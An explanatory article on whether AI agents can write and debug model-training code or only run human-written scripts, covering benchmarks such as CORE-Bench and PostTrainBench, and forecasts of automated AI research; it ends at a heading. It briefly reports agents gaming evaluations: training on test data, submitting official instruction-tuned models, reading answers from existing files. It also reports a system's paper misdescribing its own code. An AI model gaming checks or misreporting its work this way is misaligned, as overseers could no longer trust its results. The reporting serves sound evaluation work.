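# Can AI agents write and debug training code, or only run scripts that people wrote?

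## What is the difference between running training scripts and writing them?

Training a machine-learning model means running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. For most of the field's history, people wrote that program, started it, and repaired it when it broke. Language models that can issue commands on a computer now do part of this work. Some only start programs that people wrote, while others also write the program. In either case the result is a trained model saved in a folder, so someone who sees only that result can't tell whether the language model wrote the program or just ran it.

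### What training code does

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training code reads examples from a data file, splits them into tokens and feeds them to the model in groups. For each group it computes the loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted the text. For a text of T tokens and weights θ, the usual loss is

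L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

which falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that really came next. The code then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss rises, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The step size η is the learning rate. It is a hyperparameter, a number that the training code takes as given and does not learn; the batch size, meaning how many examples go into each group, is another. Real programs refine the update rule, but in PyTorch, a common programming library for this work, the core still fits in a few lines:

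```python
for batch in loader:
    loss = model(**batch).loss
    loss.backward()         # compute the gradient
    optimizer.step()        # move the weights
    optimizer.zero_grad()   # clear it for the next batch
```

The code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. Separate evaluation code then tests the checkpoint on questions that were not in the training data and counts the right answers. A falling loss does not guarantee a good score on these questions, because the loss only measures how well the model predicts whatever text the code fed to it.

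The first round of training, on huge amounts of raw text, produces a base model. Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions or do a particular task, often by fine-tuning it on a small, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning a small model can take just hours on a single GPU, which makes it a convenient test for agents.

### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents similarly and adds that the results of each step give the agent "ground truth" about its progress. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, known as a scaffold or harness, executes the commands in that text, returns the output to the model, stores notes, and ends the loop when the task is complete or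 the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The scaffold also limits what the agent can show. If a model's only tool is a "launch run" button, it cannot write training code, however well it programs.

### Who decides the steps, and who wrote the code

People often confuse two questions: whether a fixed program or the agent decides the order of the steps, and whether people or the agent wrote the training code.

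Anthropic draws a standard distinction based on control. It calls a system a "workflow" if code written in advance fixes the path and calls the model at set points, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process. People disagree about which is better. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that loops and branches belong in ordinary code, because a model that picks each next step will sometimes pick wrongly, and the errors add up over a long task. For example, a model that controls its own loop while fetching and summarising eight web pages may fetch one twice and skip another, which a three-line `for` loop would prevent. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the paper's code-driven system scored 86.8% within 15 steps, against 72.1% for the same Claude model with up to 100 steps. The comparison isn't controlled, because the lower figure comes from a public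 leaderboard. *LLM-as-Code* also describes a compromise in which the program caps the number of steps and the model chooses each one, and acknowledges that a model-driven loop may suit open-ended research better.

None of that determines who wrote the training code. A program with fixed steps can use a model to write an entire training script, and an agent that chooses its own steps may only launch existing scripts.

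| | People wrote the training code | The model wrote the training code |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixed program decides the steps** | Every night a program asks a model for a learning rate, launches the team's script with it and logs the score. | In every round a program asks a model for a complete training script, runs it and returns the score. |
| **The agent decides the steps** | An agent has a folder of finished scripts and chooses which to launch, in what order, and when to stop. | An agent starts with a base model and an empty folder, and writes, runs and corrects the training program as it sees fit. |

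A model can write training code inside a fixed loop. In one system in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a model in the role of "Researcher" writes a complete training script each round, with full freedom over architecture, loss and optimisation. A "Code Fixer" repairs the script before it runs, and a "Criticizer" gives a new direction only when progress stalls. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents post-train a base model without ready-made training code, the agent both chooses the steps and writes the code.

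Agents usually do not write the evaluation code. The Researcher and its two companions cannot alter the evaluator. The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) also change the training recipe and read scores that a separate evaluator produces.

### Five levels of authorship

An agent can write all, some or none of the code for a training job. Suppose the task is to fine-tune a small base model on arithmetic word problems. A folder holds 8,000 problems with worked solutions for training and 1,000 others for testing. People have also supplied `evaluate.py` and, in the first version of this example, `train.py`.

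**Running the script.** The agent types two lines:

```
python train.py
python evaluate.py --model out/final
```

An agent that only runs training scripts may restart a job after a crash or move it to a free GPU. Everything about how the model learns is in a file that the agent doesn't need to open.

**Setting its options.** Now the agent chooses the hyperparameters:

```
python train.py --learning-rate 1e-5 --epochs 3 --batch-size 32
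```

An agent running a training script might try six learning rates and keep the best. This can take judgement about training, but the agent can change only the settings that the script's author made adjustable. Suppose `train.py` computes the loss on the text of each arithmetic problem as well as the solution, so the model spends part of its training learning to write questions. If the script has no option to turn that off, the agent can't fix it by changing hyperparameters.

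**Editing it.** The agent opens `train.py`, finds the line that tells the loss which tokens to score, and changes it:

```python
labels = question + solution                  # before
labels = [-100] * len(question) + solution    # after
```

PyTorch's loss function skips positions with the label −100, so the loss now includes only the solution. The agent changed one line, but it had to understand the program to do so.

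Several well-known research agents work at this level. *GEAR* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a minimal system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a single agent that edits a training script, runs a short experiment and keeps the change only if the result improves. The specialist agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* started from three working recipes and improved them all. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), about a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk, shows why tuning alone often isn't enough. The agent had to deal with start-up faults in the simulator and work out how to break the reward into parts, and its work was more a mixture of research and engineering repair than a hyperparameter search.

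Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Because Claude starts with a program that already works, the test does not show whether it could have written a correct one itself.

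**Writing it from nothing.** There is no `train.py`, so the agent creates one. In outline:

```python
data   = load_problems("train.jsonl")
loader = make_batches(data, size=32)
model  = load_base_model()
# ... the training loop shown earlier ...
model.save("out/final")
```

The agent must also write the helper functions, which involve most of the decisions. Each solution needs an end marker, or the trained model may not learn when to stop. Examples of different lengths need padding, and the loss must exclude that padding. The checkpoint must be in a format that `evaluate.py` can open. When a person supplies the script, they have already made these decisions.

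Writing a script can be hard to distinguish from editing one. The Researcher in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* outputs a whole file every round, but its prompt always contains the full text of the best script so far, so it does not start from nothing. To classify a system, one has to know what was in the prompt and the folder at the start as well as what the system produced.

**Redesigning the learning method.** Here the agent changes the rule by which the model learns. Suppose it reads through the wrong answers and finds that most of them come from carrying digits in long sums. It gives the network an extra output that predicts the carry at each digit, and adds a term to the loss:

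```python
loss = text_loss + lam * carry_loss
```

It then lets `lam` shrink as carrying errors become rarer. Whether or not the idea works, what matters for the classification is that nobody gave it to the agent. An agent that replaces imitation of worked solutions with a published reinforcement-learning method is a borderline case, because it changes the learning rule but people invented the new one.

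doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a system that aims at this level directly. Its agent sits inside a training run, reads the network's internal state, and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture while the network is still learning. The broader evidence is less encouraging. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers the title's question with a "no" on early results from InnovationEval, a test of whether models can come up with a new training method.

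Ordinary development work shows a similar pattern. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI handled each part of the project on a scale from 1 to 5. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, where the AI plans, executes and iterates within goals that people set. Architecture and learning-algorithm design were at level 2 and never rose above 3. These ratings are the contributors' own impressions, and they measure independence, which is not quite the same as authorship.

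### What "the AI trained a model by itself" can mean

Suppose the arithmetic model's test score rises from 20% to 55%. You could fairly say "the AI trained a model by itself" whether the agent only ran `python train.py` or invented the carry loss. "By itself" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody stepped in during the run, that nobody supplied code, or that nobody chose the task.

The September 2026 news headline *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* has the same problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures behind it. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work is at the level "collaborates" or above. None of the work the company measured is fully autonomous.

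These labels match a scale from 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a research group's attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The scale therefore measures how much help the AI needed. An agent could have led its task whether it launched and watched a run or rewrote the optimiser. A single company-wide percentage can't distinguish these cases, but a figure for each of the more than sixty tasks on Epoch AI's list largely would.

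Success rates can also mislead, because a task may count as a success even if a human stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

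### Why forecasts depend on the level

Forecasts of automated AI research have the same ambiguity, and careful forecasters split the goal into stages. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, from a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could also replace its researchers. The difference is research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The Automated Coder needs every skill up to and including writing training code from scratch. The Superhuman AI Researcher must also redesign learning methods and know which redesigns are worth trying.

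Treating both milestones as "automated AI research" makes the revision in forecasts look smaller than it was. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second forecast gives an earlier date even though its milestone is harder to reach.

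One of the methods that Lifland and colleagues use extends the trend in Anthropic's automation levels and gives a date of late 2027. If most of the rise in those levels came from agents running and editing existing code, the trend is weak evidence about when agents will redesign learning methods. The group's biggest single reason for updating their forecast was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That estimate avoids the problem because it covers the pace of the whole process, regardless of who wrote the code.

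There is a serious argument that the lower levels alone could speed up AI research a great deal, even if agents never acquire good research taste. Anthropic points out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The argument seems right about speed, but it doesn't show that a lab could do without human researchers. In the same essay, Anthropic reports large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. In the essay's most ambitious example, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the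 scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Epoch AI warns that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small GPT-2, an early language model, is easy to score, unlike running five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who compare timelines are often talking about different things, and names the milestone explicitly, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, at a little under even odds.

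## How do agents that run prewritten scripts work?

People write the scripts and list them in the prompt for the agent's model, with a name, a short description and the available options for each. The model has to work out which script fits the request and which settings to use.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fine-tune the small base model from the arithmetic example and get the best score it can in two hours. The menu has two entries:

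```
finetune    trains a base model on a data file
            options: model, data, learning_rate, epochs
evaluate    scores a checkpoint on problems kept out of training
            options: checkpoint
```

The model reads the request and the menu, and writes:

```json
{"tool": "finetune",
 "options": {"model": "base-1b", "data": "train.jsonl",
             "learning_rate": 1e-5, "epochs": 3}}
```

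The scaffold checks that a script called `finetune` exists and that every option has an allowed value, and starts the script. When the script ends, the scaffold adds the output to the prompt:

```
finished in 31 min    final loss 0.38    checkpoint: out/run1
```

The model now reads the request, the menu and everything that has happened so far. It then writes its next call, probably `evaluate` on `out/run1`. If the score is poor, it may call `finetune` again with a higher learning rate. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or when the two hours are up.

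In this call the model decided to train first, and it picked the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). People had already decided how to compute the loss and pad the examples, and had set the batch size and checkpoint format. They had also decided that the learning rate was worth varying but not the batch size.

The order of the calls is harder to control than their content. A prompt can include a rule such as "evaluate every checkpoint before training another", but nothing forces the model to follow it. Qi and colleagues argue that a model given twenty or more such rules will follow only some of them. Whoever writes the script can enforce a rule in the code, for instance by making `finetune` run the evaluation itself.

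### From automated machine learning to HuggingGPT

Programs were choosing settings for training scripts long before language models could. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a person lists the adjustable settings and their allowed values, and a search program looks for the best combination. If Λ is the set of allowed combinations and θ(λ) stands for the weights that the script produces with settings λ, the program looks for

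λ* = argmin over λ ∈ Λ of L_val(θ(λ))

where L_val is the loss on data held back from training. The simplest method, grid search, tries everything: six learning rates, four batch sizes and three epoch counts make 72 runs. Better methods use the results so far to choose the next run. In all of them people draw up Λ beforehand. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe earlier automation of machine-learning research as largely confined to hand-crafted spaces like this one. A language model can pick from Λ more cleverly, because it can read descriptions and error messages, but a menu of locked scripts leaves Λ as people drew it.

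*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system in which a language model chose what to run. The system trained no models itself. Instead, ChatGPT chose from models that other people had already trained and published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. ChatGPT turned the user's request into a list of tasks, each with a type, a number, its inputs and the tasks it depended on. For a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as someone in a photo, the list began with pose detection. Image generation came next, with a placeholder that the program later replaced with the detected pose. For each task, the program ranked the models of the right type by downloads and showed ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few to choose from. The program ran the chosen models, and ChatGPT wrote an answer from their outputs.

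Human judges found that the system, with GPT-3.5 as the dispatcher, resolved 63% of 130 requests. They rated 78% of its plans and 84% of its model choices as reasonable. If errors in planning and model choice were independent, about 66% of requests would avoid both, so these errors could account for nearly all the failures. With Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, as the dispatcher, the success rate was 16%.

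### The AI Scientist, with and without templates

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked with university researchers to develop the AI Scientist, a system that proposes a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. In the first version, people supplied a complete working program and the agent edited it, so the agent did more than run a script but didn't write one from scratch.

Lu and colleagues prepared three of these programs, which they called templates. One trained a small model of the kind used to generate images, but on two-dimensional shapes. Another trained a small language model on text such as Shakespeare, and the third trained a model on modular arithmetic. For each idea, a coding assistant called Aider carried out up to five experiments. In each one it changed the template, ran it, took notes on the results and planned the next experiment. After a crash or a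 timeout, the system passed the error back to Aider, which could try again up to four times.

Across the three templates, Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed 154 ideas, of which 146 passed the model's own novelty check and 83 got through their experiments. Even with a working program to start from, more than 40% of the ideas that passed the check failed at the experiment stage. Each paper cost roughly $10–15.

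The system depended on templates more than outside researchers had expected. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it on research into recommender algorithms that use less energy. They had to write a training script and a plotting script in the system's own format and supply two seed ideas, although they had assumed that a prompt would be enough. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Each iteration added only 8% more characters to the code on average, which suggests that people had written much of the code in a finished experiment. One experiment meant to save energy improved accuracy but used more computation.

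A template also doesn't keep results valid once the agent can edit it. Lu and colleagues found that a few ideas tried on the language-model template leaked information about future tokens to the model, which made its predictions look better than they were. An agent that could only set options on a locked script could not have introduced that fault.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, dropped the templates. Someone had to write a new one for every topic, and running experiments in a single line had led to short-sighted work. In the second version the model writes the first program itself, and the system then grows a tree of programs:

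1. The model writes several candidate scripts, and the system runs them in parallel.
2. A script that crashes gets the label "buggy", and the system stores its error message. So does a script whose plots a second model finds misleading or unclear.
3. With a preset probability the system picks a buggy script and asks the model to repair it. Otherwise it picks a promising working script and asks for an improvement.
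4. The best script becomes the starting point for the next stage. The stages run from a working prototype through hyperparameter tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which remove parts of the method to see which ones matter.

The change let the system work on a wider range of topics. The researchers only had to put a workshop's theme in the prompt to enter a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They submitted three papers, and one received an average score of 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. It also reports that the researchers had picked the three papers from a larger output, partly by checking that the code ran and did what the idea called for. The result is good evidence that the system can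 sometimes write a sound experiment from scratch, but it gives little indication of how often.

According to a note in Sakana's code repository, quoted in lovkush's blog post *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the first version of the system has high success rates because it follows well-defined templates, while the second has lower ones and doesn't necessarily produce better papers. Runs also got longer. One complete run of the second version takes from several hours to more than 15, whereas the first version worked through about fifty ideas in 12 hours on eight GPUs. The experiments differ, so this is only a rough comparison. With nothing fixed in advance, the write-up can also fail to match the code. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of automated research systems, describes a paper in which the second version claimed to have used standard particle-physics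 simulators. The code had instead fitted a simple formula to labels it generated itself.

lovkush also disputes that the second version is free of human code. The prompt for generating ideas requires proposals that can start "from the provided codebase", and the repository contains generic Python files for loading data and training a network. This comes from a quick reading of part of the code, as the post admits. Even if it is right, a generic training file leaves far more to the agent than a finished experiment on a set topic.

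### CORE-Bench: running other people's code

Both versions of the AI Scientist mix running code with inventing and editing it. CORE-Bench comes closer to measuring the first ability alone. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, took 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences whose authors had published their code and data. An agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the output, such as the test accuracy of a neural network after ten epochs. It passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. (PaperBench, by contrast, has agents write the code for a published paper themselves.)

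Some programs give slightly different numbers on every run. The researchers therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. By the usual formula, with mean x̄ and standard deviation s over n runs, this is

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

With n = 3, t is about 4.3, so the interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. That is lenient, but answers vary for only 17 of the 181 questions.

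Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. The best agent in 2024 was GPT-4o running in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the researchers had adapted to the benchmark.

| Level | What the agent receives | Best score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 60% |
| Medium | A Dockerfile, which specifies the software environment, and instructions for running it | 58% |
| Hard | The code, the data and a README file | 21% |

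Having to launch the program barely lowered the agent's score, as the first two rows show. The score fell sharply when the agent also had to install the right libraries and find the right command. Agents would keep trying to install the same library until they hit the spending limit. Raising that limit from $4 to $10 per task only increased GPT-4o's score from 26% to 31% on the papers set aside for development.

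Scores on the hard level were still modest a year later. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both in CORE-Agent. By June 2026 agents had essentially solved the hard level. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in 15 tasks and dealt with 20 where an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. On the resulting 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and several other agents missed only one. Scores were also high on 19 new tasks, mostly from physics and engineering.

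The scaffold probably caused some of the earlier weakness. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, on the same tasks and the same reasoning setting.

Nadgir and colleagues also classified 56 failures from a comparison of four scaffolds. The largest group was wrong metrics or calculations, with 18 failures. In another 14, the agent ran out of time while trying a series of failed fixes, and six were simple dependency failures. When something broke, agents that found the cause and made a targeted fix succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the paper's original code and rewrote it. The gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code more often on harder papers.

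One of the targeted fixes was for a PyTorch program that crashed while loading data. It crashed because its 16 parallel loading processes communicated through files whose path was longer than the operating system's limit of 108 bytes. Several agents found the cause and set the number of extra processes to zero, which let the program run. Nothing was wrong with the training method, and the fault would never have appeared on the machine where the program was written.

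The agents judged their own work poorly. In repeated runs they passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so someone supervising a large batch of runs can't use it to decide which ones to check.

A near-perfect score on CORE-Bench also depends on the choice of papers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that they all come from CodeOcean, a site for sharing runnable research code, which favours projects that already work. Siegel and colleagues also kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. Results from published code in general are harder to reproduce. In a 2022 reproducibility challenge, people could fully reproduce 18 of the 28 machine-learning papers that had code and data.

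Nadgir and colleagues used a less selectively chosen set of 20 papers, including award-winning machine-learning ones. Five researchers each worked on some papers with an agent and some without. The agent finished 19 of its 25 runs without help, and working without one took about twice as long. The five researchers also wrote the study, and there were no verified answers to check against, so the results are better evidence about speed than correctness.

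### What a fixed menu gains and loses

Supplied code makes an agent more reliable mainly by giving it fewer chances to make mistakes. The agent in *CodeScientist* (2025) writes code, but its prompt provides a library of functions to import and vetted examples to copy and adapt, and instructs the model to use them as much as possible because errors are expensive. TREX, a system from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University for fine-tuning language models, includes ready-made data tools. According to Sina's *上海人工智能实验室造出了一个“AI科研助手”，能自动训练AI模型，效果媲美人类专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, these tools load, score, generate and filter training examples, and they reduced interruptions and data-processing failures. TREX's agent still turns each experimental plan into code.

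Fixed scripts also make runs comparable. If two runs of `finetune` differ only in the learning rate, then the learning rate explains the difference in their scores, apart from random variation. If the agent also rewrote the script between runs, any of its changes could be the cause. Calling a script takes a few dozen tokens, while writing a full one may take thousands, and the scaffold can reject a bad value before it wastes an hour of GPU time.

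An agent that needs a tool that isn't on its list has to wait for people to add it, and each new entry takes up space in the prompt. Shen and colleagues had to shorten their list to save space. They ranked models by downloads, so the dispatcher could never select a little-used specialist model, however well it suited the task.

A locked script can still fail when the machine it runs on changes. In one CORE-Bench task, an R package would not install alongside newer versions of other software. One agent wrote a small replacement that defined only the part of the package the program needed, patched some incompatible lines and ran the paper's full analysis. An agent that could only choose from finished scripts could not have made these fixes. People can avoid the problem by supplying the whole software environment with the script, as on CORE-Bench's medium level, but then they have to keep that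 environment working themselves.

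## Can an agent build a training pipeline from nothing?

An agent without a supplied script has to find data, write the training program, get it to run and save a model that other software can load. By March 2026 the best agents could do all of this for small language models, but the results were far weaker than the versions the models' developers had released. By November one agent could match or beat established human recipes on three harder training tasks.

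### What PostTrainBench asks for

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, a GPU common in data centres. The agent's folder contains `evaluate.py`, which scores a checkpoint on the target test, and a script that shows the time left. The agent gets no training code, data or suggested hyperparameters. It can search the web, download datasets and install packages, but nobody answers questions during the run. By the end, it must have put its best model in the folder `final_model`.

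The agent may not train on the test's questions, change the evaluation code, or use any model except the one it received. The last rule is there because the makers of the base models also publish instruction-tuned versions, which an agent could download in minutes and submit as its own. Some agents cheated. A second language model checks the code from each run for violations, and a run that it flags gets the base model's score.

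Each run pairs one of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights) with one of seven tests. The agent starts afresh on each of the 28 combinations, so each model it trains only has to do well on one test. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on every combination and the others once. One pass through all 28 costs up to about $840 in GPU time, plus between under $35 and about $910 for the agent's own model.

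### How the score works

The researchers first average an agent's results on each test over the four base models. They then combine the seven averages, giving test i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ(official) − sᵢ(base))

where s(official) is the average score of the makers' instruction-tuned models and s(base) that of the untouched base models. The overall score is

score = Σᵢ wᵢ · sᵢ(agent) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The official models are 27.5 percentage points ahead of the base models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83.5 points ahead on function calling. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained on function calling, so closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to an agent's overall score, about 6.2 points.

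The best agent in the first results was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models shown examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.227 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.225 | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench, easier part (medical advice) | 0.184 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
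| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 0.106 | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.094 | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 0.090 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.075 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| **Overall** | | **7.5%** | **18.1%** | **23.2%** | **51.1%** |

Claude Opus 4.6 therefore got about 36% of the way from the untouched base models to the official ones.

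The "base models shown examples" are the same base models, still without further training, but with a few solved questions added to the prompt. This raised the overall score from 7.5% to 18.1%. Base models often give a correct answer in a form that the evaluation code can't read. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, they score 8.5%, although random guessing would score 25%. An agent that only trained them to name one of the options would raise the overall score by 3.7 points, nearly a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's gain.

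Function calling accounts for all of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over the prompted base models. The other six tests contribute 17.5 points to its score and 18.0 to the prompted models' score, and no other agent gets above 18.0 on those six. The comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because their models had to answer in a fixed chat format, mostly without examples, while the prompted base models did not use that format. Still, it suggests that on most tests the agents' training mainly brought out abilities the base model already had. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach roughly 30% by teaching format and instruction-following alone, and that reaching 50% will require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model's outputs.

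Epoch AI, which charts the public leaderboard, describes the overall score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The score does cover 28 combinations, but more than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's gain comes from one test.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML 2026 conference, reports that the best agent scored 27.9%, while the official models still scored 51.1%.

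The scaffold made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex CLI but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode as in Claude Code. Qwen3 Max, a weaker model, did poorly even in Claude Code. It scored 7.4%, slightly below the original base models, and many of its runs ended within three hours without a usable checkpoint.

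Agents also left much of their time unused. When given twenty hours, they often stopped before the tenth, so the researchers dropped that experiment. With a one-hour limit, agents reached 10–12%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained little beyond five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

### The win on function calling

Function calling means turning a plain-language request into a call with the right name and exact arguments, like the `finetune` call an agent writes to launch a script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on the function-calling test, while Google's instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, which Hugging Face had trained with tool use in mind.

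The result is impressive given that the agent had one GPU for ten hours, while official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. But Google was building a general assistant that also had to chat, reason and write in many languages. The agent could sacrifice those abilities to score higher on one test, and nobody measured what its model had lost.

The 89% is also a selected result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on function calling over all its runs, with a standard deviation of about 51 points, so some runs went very well and others achieved almost nothing. The agent trained on the test's own data in some of these runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent, but its average of 75.9% is still below the official models' 85.0%.

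Rank and colleagues report a third win, on GPQA, where an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for the official model. The test has 448 questions, so the difference is about nine answers and could easily be due to chance.

### One run from start to finish

In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions for HumanEval. The agent began with a list of seven tasks, checked the timer and the GPU, and tested the unmodified model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved.

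The agent then searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote `train.py`. The program used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It did this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The program also filtered out any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, to keep test problems out of the training data.

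In outline, the agent launched the program three times:

```
python train.py --epochs 2 --batch-size 4
python train.py --epochs 1 --batch-size 8 --max-samples 20000
python train.py --epochs 2 --max-samples 30000
```

The first run used all 203,178 examples. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, more than half of the agent's ten-hour budget, with the run 38% complete. Nothing was wrong with the program, but it needed almost 15 hours to finish. The agent could have seen this from the progress bar in the first few minutes.

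With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, made one pass instead of two and doubled the batch size. This run finished, but `evaluate.py` could not load the result because `preprocessor_config.json` was missing. The agent worked out that because Gemma 3 also accepts images, the loading software needs this file of settings for preparing them, even if the model is only given text. The agent downloaded the file from the original model's page, and the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

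The agent used 30,000 examples and two passes for the last run, which raised the score to 37.3%. It copied the model into `final_model` and finished after 9 hours and 20 minutes. The run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in model fees.

The score rose from 0 on 20 problems to 37.3% on 150, a difference much too large to be chance. A better prompt could not have produced this gain, since the base model solves only 0.5% of HumanEval even with examples. The agent wrote good enough code throughout but lost most of its time to poor planning. This fits the view in *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that autonomous post-training is not just a coding problem.

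### What "from nothing" leaves out

The agents in PostTrainBench wrote their own training scripts, often several versions of them. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote between three and eight per task. But every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and did it with ready-made trainers from Hugging Face's libraries. The heart of such a script looks something like this:

```python
trainer = SFTTrainer(model=model, train_dataset=data, peft_config=lora)
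trainer.train()
```

People wrote the loop inside `trainer.train()` that computes the loss, finds the gradient and updates the weights. The agent still had to choose and filter the data, format the examples, set the hyperparameters and save a model that loads. Most engineers fine-tune models this way too. PostTrainBench therefore tests whether an agent can assemble a pipeline from good parts, and gives less evidence about whether it could build the parts.

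*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal et al., 2026) makes the same distinction when it compares existing benchmarks. It credits PostTrainBench with full freedom of design, but not with "independent implementation", its term for requiring agents to build the core components. Its own benchmark, from November 2026, tries to require both.

### Building more of the machinery

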